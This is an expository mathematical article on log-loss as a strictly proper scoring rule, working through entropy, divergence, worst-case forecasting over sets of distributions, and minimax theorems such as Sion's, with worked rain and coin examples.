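# Log-loss as a strictly proper scoring rule, and why the best worst-case forecast is a worst-case distribution

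## What are log-loss, entropy and a worst-case forecast?

Log-loss penalizes a probability forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that happened. A forecast of a 90% chance of rain gets a penalty of 0.105 if it rains and 2.303 if it stays dry. Log-loss is strictly proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 60%, for example, has a higher expected penalty if they say anything else.

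Because log-loss is strictly proper, a forecaster who knows the probabilities minimises the expected penalty by announcing them. Strict propriety does not directly determine what to announce when the forecaster knows only that the chance of rain is between 60% and 90% but must give a single number. One cautious policy is to choose the number whose highest expected penalty over that range is lowest. Under log-loss, the resulting forecast is itself one of the distributions the forecaster thought possible, and it is the one under which outcomes are hardest to predict. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, trace this result back at least to work by Topsøe in 1979 and extend it to many other kinds of loss.

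### The loss, and why it is a logarithm

The outcome space X is the set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which happens. For now, we assume X is finite. A distribution over X gives each outcome x a nonnegative probability, and these probabilities add up to one. The distribution P, with probabilities p(x), describes how outcomes really arise, and the distribution q is the forecast.

A scoring rule assigns a loss to each pair of outcome and forecast. Log-loss is the scoring rule

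loss = −ln q(x),

where x is the outcome that occurred. Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, a set of course notes, give the example of a forecast with 20% for rain, 30% for snow and 50% for neither. If it snows, the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. A rival who gave snow only 10% loses 2.30. A forecast of zero for something that then happens costs an infinite amount, and this will cause some trouble later on.

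Before the outcome is known, what counts is the expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their true probabilities:

L(P, q) = Σ p(x) · (−ln q(x)), summing over all x in X.

Data compression gives one reason for using a logarithm. Suppose someone must record outcomes in binary, giving each outcome its own codeword, and no codeword may be the beginning of another. An outcome with a codeword of k binary digits then corresponds to a forecast probability of 2 to the power −k. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 match the forecast ½, ¼, ¼. Conversely, an outcome with forecast probability q(x) needs about −log₂ q(x) digits. So log-loss is code length in different units, and a poor forecast corresponds to a code that uses more digits than necessary on average. Natural logarithms measure the loss in nats and binary ones in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats.

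The other answer comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who reinvests all winnings, betting a fraction q(x) of current capital on each outcome x with a bookmaker who keeps no cut. When x occurs, the capital is multiplied by q(x) times the odds. The logarithm of the capital therefore changes by ln q(x) plus a term for the odds, which the gambler's stakes do not affect. Over many bets these changes add up, so lower average log-loss means faster growth. Kelly showed that growth is fastest when the stakes equal the true probabilities, whatever odds the bookmaker posts. For example, if an event has a true chance of 60% and the bets are at even money, staking 60% of the capital on it and 40% against it makes the capital grow by about 2% a bet in the long run. Stakes of 75% and 25% also favour the more likely outcome, but they shrink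 the capital by about 3% a bet.

An early source for log-loss is Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992), which grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. Good wanted a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately, and he mentioned the link with information theory.

### Proper rules, entropy and divergence

Some plausible penalties don't encourage accuracy. Suppose the loss is one minus the probability given to what happened. A forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of snow and reports 60% has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Reporting 100% instead lowers the expected loss to 0.40. Zhang and Ding use this rule, in the form of a reward, to show how a sensible-looking score can reward exaggeration.

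A scoring rule is proper if, for every P, no forecast has a lower expected loss than P itself. It is strictly proper if every forecast other than P has a higher expected loss. The penalty in the last paragraph is not proper. A rule that gives every forecast the same loss is proper but useless, because honesty makes no difference to the loss. Log-loss is strictly proper, as the next section proves.

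Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 proposed a squared-error penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. The word "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968, according to Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. That paper treats scores as rewards to be maximized, while most recent work treats them as losses to be minimized.

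Even a forecaster who knows P exactly will usually lose something, because knowing the chances is not knowing the outcome. The entropy of P, written H(P), is the lowest expected loss achievable when outcomes follow P. For log-loss the best forecast is P, so

H(P) = L(P, P) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

with an outcome of probability zero contributing nothing. This is Shannon entropy. It is zero when one outcome is certain and, for a yes-or-no event, reaches its highest value of 0.693 at even chances. An event with a 60% chance has entropy 0.673, and one with a 90% chance 0.325. Other scoring rules come with entropies of their own. Under Brier's squared error, a yes-or-no event with chance p has entropy p(1 − p).

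Whatever the forecaster loses beyond the entropy is the price of the wrong forecast. This excess is the divergence,

KL(P‖q) = L(P, q) − H(P) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

or in full the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, sets it out, the whole scheme rests on one inequality: the expected log-loss is never below the entropy, and equals it only when the forecast is the true distribution. Saying 75% when the true chance is 60% costs 0.727 on average, and 0.673 of that was unavoidable, so the divergence is 0.054. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Saying 60% when the truth is 75% costs an excess of 0.050, which is close to 0.054 but not the same.

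### When the forecaster has only a set

So far we have assumed a single distribution P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of how confident to be that the world will have warmed by over four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems a fair answer, it is hard to say why it is better than 0.75001. Many people who work on belief and evidence think that a set of distributions sometimes describes a forecaster's uncertainty better than any one of them. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set. We write it as Γ, and it contains the distributions that the forecaster regards as possible.

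In a well-known example, an urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the others are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Every distribution in Γ gives red a probability of ⅓, blue a probability from 0 to ⅔, and yellow the remainder. Γ is a set of whole distributions because separate ranges for blue and yellow would leave out the fact that their probabilities always add up to ⅔.

This Γ is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. Later arguments rely heavily on this property. Philosophers disagree about what a credal set represents. Some take it to represent a correct probability that the forecaster does not know, and others a state of belief that is itself indeterminate. The mathematics below is the same on either reading.

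### The game between forecaster and Nature

A worst case is easiest to analyze as a game between a forecaster and "Nature", decision theory's usual name for whatever determines the outcome. Nature picks a distribution P from Γ. Without seeing P, the forecaster picks a forecast q, which can be any distribution inside or outside Γ, and incurs the expected loss L(P, q). Treating Nature as an opponent who wants a high loss is only a way to calculate the worst case.

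The forecaster's side of the problem is to find

min over q of max over P in Γ of L(P, q),

or the min-max for short. A forecast that achieves it is a minimax forecast: its highest expected loss over Γ is as low as possible. Reading from the left, the forecaster commits first and Nature answers with the most damaging member of Γ.

Now let Nature commit first, with the forecaster replying in full knowledge of P. The value of this version is

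max over P in Γ of min over q of L(P, q),

the max-min. The inner minimum is familiar, since the lowest expected loss against a known P is its entropy. So Nature's best choice is a member of Γ with the highest entropy, and such a member is a worst-case distribution, written P\*. Even the best reply to it loses more than the best reply to any other member would. (Where no forecast or distribution exactly achieves the best value, greatest lower bounds and least upper bounds replace min and max. In the rain example below they are not needed.)

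The max-min never exceeds the min-max. For any distribution P′ in Γ and any forecast q′,

min over q of L(P′, q) ≤ L(P′, q′) ≤ max over P in Γ of L(P, q′).

The left end does not depend on q′ and the right end does not depend on P′, so the inequality still holds when we choose P′ to maximize the left end and q′ to minimize the right end. This proves that moving second is never a disadvantage, and the proof does not use any property of logarithms.

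Moving second can be a large advantage. Take a different game, in which Nature lays a coin heads or tails and a guesser must name one side, losing 1 if he is wrong. If the guesser sees the coin first, he loses nothing, so the max-min is 0. If he has to commit first, he can lose 1 whichever side he names, so the min-max is 1.

In some games no such gap exists. A saddle point is a pair, a distribution P\* in Γ and a forecast q\*, from which neither side gains by changing alone:

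L(P, q\*) ≤ L(P\*, q\*) ≤ L(P\*, q) for every P in Γ and every q.

Nature cannot raise the loss by changing P\* alone, and the forecaster cannot lower it by changing q\* alone, so (P\*, q\*) is a saddle point. When a game has a saddle point, the loss under optimal play is the same whichever player moves first.

### Rain between 0.6 and 0.9

The example that will run through the following sections has two outcomes, rain and no rain. The forecaster knows that the chance of rain is at least 0.6 and at most 0.9, and nothing more. Γ is the set of all distributions in that range, and a forecast is a single number q for the probability of rain. If the true chance is p, the expected loss is

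−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

For a fixed forecast, this is a straight line in p. A straight line over an interval is highest at one of its ends, so only 0.6 and 0.9 need checking.

| Forecast of rain | Expected loss if the chance is 0.6 | Expected loss if the chance is 0.9 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| 0.75 | 0.727 | 0.398 | 0.727 |

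The forecast 0.5 is an equalizer forecast, meaning that it has the same expected loss under every distribution in Γ, whatever the chance of rain. The midpoint, 0.75, which many people would probably choose as a compromise, has the highest worst-case expected loss of the three. Its expected loss is much lower when rain is very likely, but its worst case is at the other end of the range, where rain is least likely. The forecast 0.6 has the lowest worst-case expected loss, as the last column shows. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65 are both slightly worse, with a worst case of about 0.678.

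So the best worst-case forecast seems to be 0.6, at the edge of the range, even though it wasn't required to lie in the range. This property is useful in practice. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) deals with data labelled by rough automatic rules instead of by people, and it computes label probabilities by minimising worst-case expected log-loss over a set of distributions. It uses log-loss partly because the rule is strictly proper, so the resulting probabilities always fall inside their confidence intervals.

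The figure 0.673 is also the entropy of an event with a 60% chance. Within the range, entropy falls as rain becomes more likely, to 0.562 at 0.75 and 0.325 at 0.9. So the worst-case distribution is also 0.6, and the max-min is 0.673. Since the min-max cannot be lower than the max-min, no forecast can have a lower worst-case expected loss than 0.6 does. This confirms the answer but doesn't explain it. The inequality allows a gap between the max-min and the min-max, as with the coin, but here they are equal.

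Grünwald and Dawid find that for log-loss, under very general conditions, the order of minimum and maximum can be changed without changing the value if Γ is convex and closed (roughly, it includes its own boundary). A forecaster who has to commit first then does no worse than one who learns P and then replies. The two solutions are also the same distribution, because log-loss is strictly proper and so the only best reply to a worst-case distribution is that distribution itself. Equal values alone would not guarantee this, since without strict propriety a worst-case distribution might have several best replies, some of which do badly against other members of Γ.

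## Why is log-loss strictly proper?

The match between the best worst-case forecast and the worst-case distribution relies on log-loss being strictly proper. There are two standard proofs that it is. One uses a few lines of algebra and a single fact about logarithms. The other is geometric and also shows how to construct every other proper rule. In *Convexity and incentive design*, Border credits Good with proving in 1951 that the logarithm gives a strictly proper rule.

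### The proof by algebra

For every positive number t,

ln t ≤ t − 1,

with equality only at t = 1. To check this, look at the difference t − 1 − ln t. Its slope is 1 − 1/t, which is negative below t = 1 and positive above it. The difference therefore falls until t = 1 and rises afterwards, and at t = 1 it is zero.

By the definition of divergence,

L(P, q) = H(P) + KL(P‖q),

and the forecaster's choice of q affects only the divergence. So we need to show that the divergence is never negative, and that it is zero only when q = P. Suppose for now that q gives a positive probability to every outcome that can happen. Let all sums run over the outcomes with p(x) > 0, and apply the inequality with t = q(x)/p(x):

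KL(P‖q) = −Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) ≥ −Σ p(x) (q(x)/p(x) − 1) = 1 − Σ q(x).

Forecast probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the right-hand side is at least zero. This proves that log-loss is proper. If the divergence is zero, the inequality must hold with equality for every outcome in the sum, so q(x) = p(x) for each of them. These probabilities add up to 1, so q assigns probability zero to all other outcomes. The forecast therefore equals P, and log-loss is strictly proper.

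If a forecast gives probability zero to an outcome that can happen, its expected loss is infinite, because the loss is infinite whenever that outcome occurs. Such a forecast is never the best one, since forecasting P has expected loss H(P), which is at most ln n when there are n outcomes. If an outcome cannot happen, the forecaster never incurs its loss, so we count its term as zero even when that loss is infinite. Giving it probability zero therefore adds nothing to the expected loss. Giving it positive probability raises the expected loss, because that probability has to come from outcomes that can happen. The quantity 1 − Σ q(x) above is the total probability that the forecast gives to impossible outcomes.

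Log-loss penalizes ruling out a possible outcome far more than allowing for an impossible one. If a forecast reserves 1% for an impossible outcome and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion, its expected loss rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If it gives zero probability to an outcome that has a 1% chance, its expected loss is infinite.

The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule* also gives a proof by calculus. Setting the derivatives of the expected score to zero shows that p(x)/q(x) is the same for every outcome, and since both distributions sum to 1, that ratio is 1. This finds the answer quickly, but forecasts that contain zeros need a separate argument.

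For an example with three outcomes, suppose tomorrow will be dry with probability 0.5, snowy with probability 0.3 and rainy with probability 0.2. The entropy is 1.030. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.122. The divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 = 0.0920.

The first term is negative because exaggerating the chance of a dry day lowers the loss when the day is dry. The extra losses on snowy and rainy days outweigh this gain, and the proof shows that the same is true for any P and any wrong forecast.

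### The proof by tangent planes

With two outcomes, the graph of entropy against the true chance of rain is an arch that peaks at 0.5. On the same axes, the expected loss of a fixed forecast of 0.75 is a straight line from 1.386, the loss if it stays dry, down to 0.288, the loss if it rains. The line touches the arch at 0.75, where the forecast is correct, and lies above it everywhere else, so it is the tangent to the arch at 0.75. The vertical gap between the line and the arch is the divergence, which at a true chance of 0.6 is the 0.054 found earlier.

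The construction also works in reverse. Start with any concave function H on the set of distributions, meaning that a chord between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. For each forecast q, take the plane that is tangent to H at q. Define the loss for outcome x as the height of this plane at the corner where x is certain. As a formula,

loss = H(q) + h(x) − Σ q(y) h(y), summing over all y in X,

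where h(x) is the slope of H at q as the probability of x increases.

The expected loss under P is the average of these corner heights, weighted by P, which is the height of the plane at P. A plane tangent to a concave function never passes below it, so the expected loss is at least H(P). Forecasting P achieves H(P), because the plane for that forecast touches the graph at P. Every rule built this way is therefore proper.

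The rule is strictly proper if H is strictly concave, meaning that chords lie strictly below the graph between their endpoints. Suppose the tangent plane at q also touched the graph at another distribution P. Halfway between P and q, the plane's height would be the average of H(P) and H(q), which is less than the height of the graph there. But a tangent plane to a concave function never passes below its graph.

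Every proper rule arises in this way, apart from some technical exceptions. For a fixed forecast the expected loss is linear in P, and the entropy is the lowest of all these linear functions, which makes it concave. Strict propriety makes it strictly concave, by an argument that Waghmare and Ziegel give. Let M be an even mixture of two different distributions P and Q. Then

H(M) = ½L(P, M) + ½L(Q, M) > ½H(P) + ½H(Q),

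because M is not the best forecast for either P or Q.

John McCarthy published a version of this result in 1956, without proof according to Border, and Leonard Savage gave another in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous treatment that also covers infinite outcome spaces. Their theorem applies to regular rules. With finitely many outcomes, a rule is regular if the loss is finite except possibly for outcomes to which the forecast gave zero probability. Where H has a kink, several planes touch it, and any of them can be used.

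To recover log-loss, let H be Shannon entropy, −Σ q(y) ln q(y). Its slope in the probability of x is h(x) = −ln q(x) − 1, and the average of these slopes under q is H(q) − 1. The formula gives

loss = H(q) − ln q(x) − 1 − (H(q) − 1) = −ln q(x).

Shannon entropy is strictly concave because each term −t ln t has second derivative −1/t, which is negative. This completes the second proof. As q(x) approaches zero, the slope grows without limit and the tangent plane becomes vertical at the edge, which is the geometric form of the infinite penalty.

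### Three rules for comparison

The table shows expected losses in the three-outcome example under log-loss and three other rules. The true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Forecast (dry, snow, rain) | Log-loss | Linear score | Zero-one loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.030 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.099 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.122 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
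| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The linear score is the penalty 1 − q(x), which rewarded exaggeration in the two-outcome case above. Its expected value, 1 − Σ p(x)q(x), is linear in the forecast, so a forecaster can always minimize it by giving the most likely outcome probability 1. Here that means claiming a dry day is certain, which lowers the expected loss from 0.62 for the honest forecast to 0.50. In the geometric picture, the linear score's planes cut through the graph of the honest forecast's expected loss instead of lying tangent to it.

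Zero-one loss is 0 if the outcome that the forecast ranks as most likely happens, and 1 otherwise. (When several outcomes tie for first place, they share the credit.) The loss depends only on which outcome ranks first, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. The expected loss is never below 1 minus the highest true probability, and an honest forecast achieves this, so the rule is proper. It isn't strictly proper, since forecasts of 51% and 99% rain always get the same loss. The graph of its entropy has flat faces, and a plane lying along a face touches it at many points. These ties will cause trouble in the worst-case game.

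The Brier score for several outcomes is the sum of the squared errors on all of them, (1 − q(x))² for the outcome x that happened and q(y)² for each of the others. For a yes-or-no event, this is twice the single squared error. The score comes from the strictly concave entropy 1 − Σ p(x)², and its divergence is the sum of the squared differences between P and q. The loss expands to 1 − 2q(x) + Σ q(y)², where the sum includes every outcome. Without that sum, the score would be linear, and a forecaster could lower their expected loss by exaggerating.

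For yes-or-no events, a theorem of Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, relates proper scoring rules to practical decisions. Suppose protection against rain costs c, and being caught unprotected costs 1. Someone who acts on the forecast buys protection when the forecast probability of rain exceeds c. Buying it on a dry day wastes c, and failing to buy it on a wet day costs 1 − c more than necessary. Every proper rule that satisfies mild continuity conditions is, up to constants, a weighted total of these losses over all values of c. It is strictly proper if every interval of c has some weight. Zero-one loss puts all its weight at c = ½, while the Brier score weights all values of c equally. Log-loss uses weights proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), so it gives much more weight to decisions where protection is very cheap or very expensive.

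### What only the logarithm can do

Log-loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) studied tests in which students assign probabilities to the possible answers. They found that, with three or more possible answers, log-loss is essentially the only rule that is both local and strictly proper.

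McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof. Suppose the loss is f(q(x)) for some smooth function f, and let the true probabilities be p₁, p₂ and p₃. If honesty is optimal, then moving a tiny amount of forecast probability from the second outcome to the first, or back again, must leave the expected loss unchanged to first order. This requires

p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂).

When there is a third outcome, p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so t f′(t) must be the same for every t between 0 and 1. (Two values that add up to 1 or more can't be compared directly, but each can be compared with the same small third value.) If the common value is −c, then f′(t) = −c/t, and f(t) is −c ln t plus a constant. McCutcheon also proves this without assuming that f is smooth. If different outcomes may have different functions, those functions must share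 the same c but can have different additive constants.

With only two outcomes the argument fails, because p₂ has to be 1 − p₁. The condition then requires only that t f′(t) have the same value at t and at 1 − t, so f can be chosen almost freely on one half of the range. The Brier penalty (1 − t)², for example, meets the condition because t f′(t) = −2t(1 − t), which doesn't change when t and 1 − t are swapped. Locality also doesn't restrict the rules for a yes-or-no event, since the probability of what happened determines the other one. Shuford and colleagues describe a way to generate a virtually unlimited number of strictly proper rules for two answers, and *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states the uniqueness result only for more than two outcomes.

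McCutcheon argues that locality is desirable, using an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy splits the remaining 0.3 into 0.1 for a six and 0.2 for any other number, while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads. Under the Brier score, Amy loses 0.14 and Beatrice loses 0.135, although they disagreed only about a die roll that didn't happen. Under log-loss, both lose 0.357.

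The logarithm also lets a scorer add up losses in stages. The probability of two events together is the probability of one times the conditional probability of the other, so their log-losses add up. McCutcheon compares two forecasters who both treat rain in New York and Tokyo as independent. The first gives each city a ½ chance of rain, the second gives New York ⅓ and Tokyo ⅘, and it rains in both. If we add the squared errors for the two cities, the second forecaster has the lower loss, 0.484 against 0.5. If we apply the Brier score to the four joint outcomes, the first has the lower loss, 0.75 against 0.844. With either method, log-loss is 1.386 for the first forecaster and 1.322 for the second.

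Locality also has drawbacks. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that give credit for near misses. If the temperature is 21 degrees, someone who expected 20 made a better forecast than someone who expected 5, but log-loss ignores this unless the first forecaster gave 21 a higher probability. With three or more outcomes, locality also makes the infinite penalty unavoidable. Shuford and colleagues, whom McCutcheon quotes, doubted that anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that theories seldom give good reasons for choosing a probability of 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference can be decisive under log-loss.

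McCutcheon replies that a forecaster who gave a one-in-a-trillion chance to an event that then happened loses only 40 bits, or about 28 nats. Very small errors also matter little on average. If a coin has a 10⁻⁵ chance of landing on its edge or otherwise failing to give a result, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ adds only about 0.0001 nats to the expected loss per toss. This reply seems right for small positive probabilities and a modest number of rare outcomes, but it doesn't cover a forecast of exactly zero. McCutcheon accepts the infinite penalty in that case as fair, because such a forecaster would keep betting against the event at any odds.

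### How close is a nearly optimal forecast?

Strict propriety says that a wrong forecast costs something, but not how much. Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound. The total variation distance between P and q, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It equals half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all outcomes. The inequality is

KL(P‖q) ≥ 2 · TV².

In the three-outcome example, the forecast of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a TV of 0.2. By the bound, its excess loss must be at least 0.08, and the actual excess is 0.092. The bound also implies that if a forecaster's expected loss is within 0.02 of the entropy, the forecast probability of every event is within 0.1 of its true probability.

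The proof uses the fact that log-losses add up in stages. Let A be the event containing all outcomes to which P gives more probability than q does, and write a = P(A) and b = q(A), so that TV = a − b. Forecasting the outcome amounts to forecasting whether A happens and then which outcome occurs within A or outside it. The total divergence is the divergence for the first of these forecasts plus an average divergence for the second, and the second part is never negative. So it is enough to prove the inequality for a single yes-or-no event:

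a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≥ 2(a − b)².

For fixed a, the left side minus the right side has slope (b − a)(1/(b(1 − b)) − 4) in b. Since b(1 − b) is never more than ¼, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls as b rises towards a, is zero at b = a, and rises after that.

There is no matching upper bound on the divergence in terms of TV. A forecast that gives zero probability to an outcome with a 1% chance can have a TV of only 0.01 from the true distribution, but the divergence is infinite. The Brier score has the opposite weakness when there are many outcomes, because its excess can be small even when the TV is large. Suppose P is uniform over 500 outcomes and the forecast is uniform over those and 500 others. The TV is 0.5 and the log-loss excess is 0.693, but the Brier excess is only 0.001.

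### Densities and infinite entropy

If the outcome x is a real number, such as a temperature, the forecast is a probability density q and log-loss is −ln q(x). The algebraic proof still holds with integrals in place of sums, but uniqueness is weaker. Changing a density at a single point changes no probabilities, so it does not affect the expected loss. The best density is therefore unique only up to a set of measure zero (here, a set of zero length), which is why Grünwald and Dawid state strict propriety for distributions rather than densities.

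Densities can exceed 1, so losses can be negative, and the losses also depend on the unit of measurement. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds ln 1.8, or 0.588, to every loss and to the entropy, but leaves the divergence unchanged. Log-loss can fail badly if the outcomes are not really continuous. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting competition where the data took discrete values but entrants submitted densities, so log-loss encouraged them to place artificially high spikes on those values.

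A strictly proper loss can still penalize underestimates and overestimates unequally, and Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that many common proper losses do. For example, when a normal distribution is forecast with the correct mean, forecasting half the true variance adds 0.153 to the expected log-loss, while forecasting double adds 0.097.

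Infinite entropy causes a different problem. Suppose the outcome is a whole number n, from 2 upwards, with probability proportional to 1/(n (ln n)²). These probabilities have a finite sum, but the entropy is infinite. Every forecast then has infinite expected loss, including the true distribution, so comparing expected losses cannot single out the best one. Grünwald and Dawid deal with this by taking the difference before the average. They call P a best reply if, for every forecast q, the expected value of

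−ln q(x) − (−ln p(x))

under P is at least zero. This expected value is the divergence KL(P‖q), which is well defined even when both expected losses are infinite. By the same inequality as before, it is zero only when q and P are the same distribution.

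## When can the minimum and the maximum change places?

In the rain example the min-max and the max-min are both 0.673, but for some choices of Γ they differ. Suppose a box holds two bent coins, one with a 10% chance of heads and the other with a 90% chance. Someone tosses one of them, and the forecaster does not know which. Γ then has only two members. L(p, q) is the expected log-loss when the chance of heads is p and the forecast of heads is q.

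Each coin has entropy 0.325, so the max-min is 0.325. A forecaster who has to commit first does much worse. The loss is linear in p, so for any forecast q

½L(0.1, q) + ½L(0.9, q) = L(0.5, q) ≥ 0.693,

where the inequality holds because 0.693 is the entropy of a fair coin. At least one of the two losses on the left must therefore be 0.693 or more. The forecast 0.5 loses exactly 0.693 under both coins, so it is the minimax forecast, and the gap between the two values is 0.368. The forecast also lies outside Γ, since neither coin is fair.

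Now let Γ contain every chance from 0.1 to 0.9. Each new member is a mixture of the two coins. For example, picking one of the coins at random and tossing it gives heads with a chance of 0.5. These additions make no difference to a forecaster who commits first, because the highest loss is still at one end of the range, as in the rain example. *Robust Forecasting* (2020) uses the same fact for yes-or-no events. But nature's side changes, because the highest entropy in Γ rises from 0.325 to 0.693. The max-min and the min-max are now equal, and the forecast 0.5 belongs to Γ.

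Adding all mixtures of the distributions in Γ is equivalent to letting Nature choose a distribution from Γ at random. Once Γ is convex, Nature gains nothing by randomizing further because, as Grünwald and Dawid point out, the average of the randomly chosen distributions is already in Γ and gives the same expected loss.

### Von Neumann's theorem

The coin-guessing game from the first section had a max-min of 0 and a min-max of 1. Suppose Nature can now lay heads with any probability a, and the guesser can name heads with any probability b. The guesser's expected loss is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. If either player chooses ½, the expected loss is ½ whatever the other does, so the max-min and the min-max are both ½.

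John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the max-min also equals the min-max in every finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain. Each player has a finite number of moves and chooses a probability for each one, so the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. *The Minimax Property in Infinite Two-Person Win-Lose Games* (Holzman, 2025) explains that the advantage of moving second disappears when both players can randomize. The second player learns the first player's probabilities, but not which move they will produce.

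This theorem does not cover log-loss, which is curved in q rather than linear. Von Neumann's more general version, which Simons's survey *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs* dates to 1937, allows curved payoffs on compact convex sets but requires them to be continuous. Log-loss does not meet that requirement because it can jump from a finite value to infinity.

### Sion's theorem

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, replaced continuity with a weaker condition. Let U and V be convex sets, at least one of them compact. A maximizer picks u from U, a minimizer picks v from V, and the payoff f(u, v) is a real number. Suppose that

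- for each fixed v, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in u;
- for each fixed u, f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in v.

Then

sup over u of inf over v of f(u, v) = inf over v of sup over u of f(u, v),

where sup is the least upper bound and inf the greatest lower bound. (The sets must lie in linear topological spaces, where addition and scaling are continuous operations. Ordinary Euclidean space is one, and it is enough for finitely many outcomes.)

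The two coins show why the sets must be convex. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (Calder, 2025) gives a smaller example. The maximizer picks −1 or 1, the minimizer picks any number from −1 to 1, and the payoff is the product of the two numbers. The max-min is −1 and the min-max is 0. If the maximizer may also pick the numbers in between, both values are 0.

A function is quasi-convex if, for every level c, the points where its value is at most c form a convex set. On a line, such a function cannot have two separate dips. Every convex function is quasi-convex, but some quasi-convex functions, such as the square root of |x|, are not convex. A function is quasi-concave if, for every c, the points where its value is at least c form a convex set, so on a line it cannot have two separate peaks. Without quasi-concavity, the order of play can matter. Suppose the maximizer chooses x and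 the minimizer chooses y, both from 0 to 1, and the payoff is (x − y)². For a fixed y strictly between 0 and 1, the payoff has a peak at each end of the range of x, so it is not quasi-concave in x. The minimizer can hold the payoff to 0 by copying x if he moves second, but only to ¼, by choosing y = ½, if he moves first.

In Euclidean space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. In general, a set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of them also cover it. Equivalently, whenever a collection of its closed subsets has no point in common, finitely many of them also have no point in common.

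Holzman's standard example of a game without compactness is the larger number game. Each player names a positive whole number, which may be chosen at random, and the maximizer receives 1 if her number is at least as large as the minimizer's, and 0 otherwise. If the maximizer commits to her probabilities first, the minimizer can name a number so large that her chance of matching or exceeding it is below any given positive level, because her probabilities add up to 1. The max-min is therefore 0, and by the same argument with the roles reversed the min-max is 1. The sets of strategies are convex, and the expected payoff is linear and continuous in each player's probabilities (if we measure distance by total variation). But neither set is compact, because probability can shift to larger and larger numbers without the strategies approaching any limit. Holzman proved that if one side always wins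 outright in a game, and no selection of its moves reproduces the larger number game, then the max-min equals the min-max in that game and in every smaller game made from its moves.

### Jumps in the payoff

A function is lower semicontinuous if, for every level c, the points where its value is at most c form a closed set. Its value may drop suddenly at a single point but may not jump up there. The reverse holds for an upper semicontinuous function.

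Sion gives a game in which only upper semicontinuity fails. Both players choose numbers from 0 to 1. The payoff is 0 if the minimizer picks 0 and the maximizer's number is below ½, or if the minimizer picks 1 and the maximizer's number is at least ½. Otherwise it is 1. A minimizer who moves second can always get 0, and a maximizer who moves second can always get 1. Upper semicontinuity fails when the minimizer picks 1, because the payoff is 1 if the maximizer's number is just below ½ but drops to 0 at ½.

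In that game randomizing closes the gap, since each player can guarantee ½ by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game where randomizing isn't enough. The maximizer again picks x and the minimizer y, both from 0 to 1. The payoff is

- 1 if y < x or y > x + ½;
- −1 if x < y < x + ½;
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½.

*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) restates the solution. The maximizer can guarantee ⅓, and no more, by choosing 0, ½ and 1 with equal probability. No other strategy guarantees more. If she puts a probability of at most ⅓ on numbers below ½, the minimizer replies with y = 1, and her expected payoff is at most that probability. If she puts more than ⅓ there, then more than ⅓ lies below some y slightly less than ½, and the minimizer replies with that y. She then loses 1 with a probability above ⅓ and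 wins at most 1 otherwise, so her expected payoff is below ⅓.

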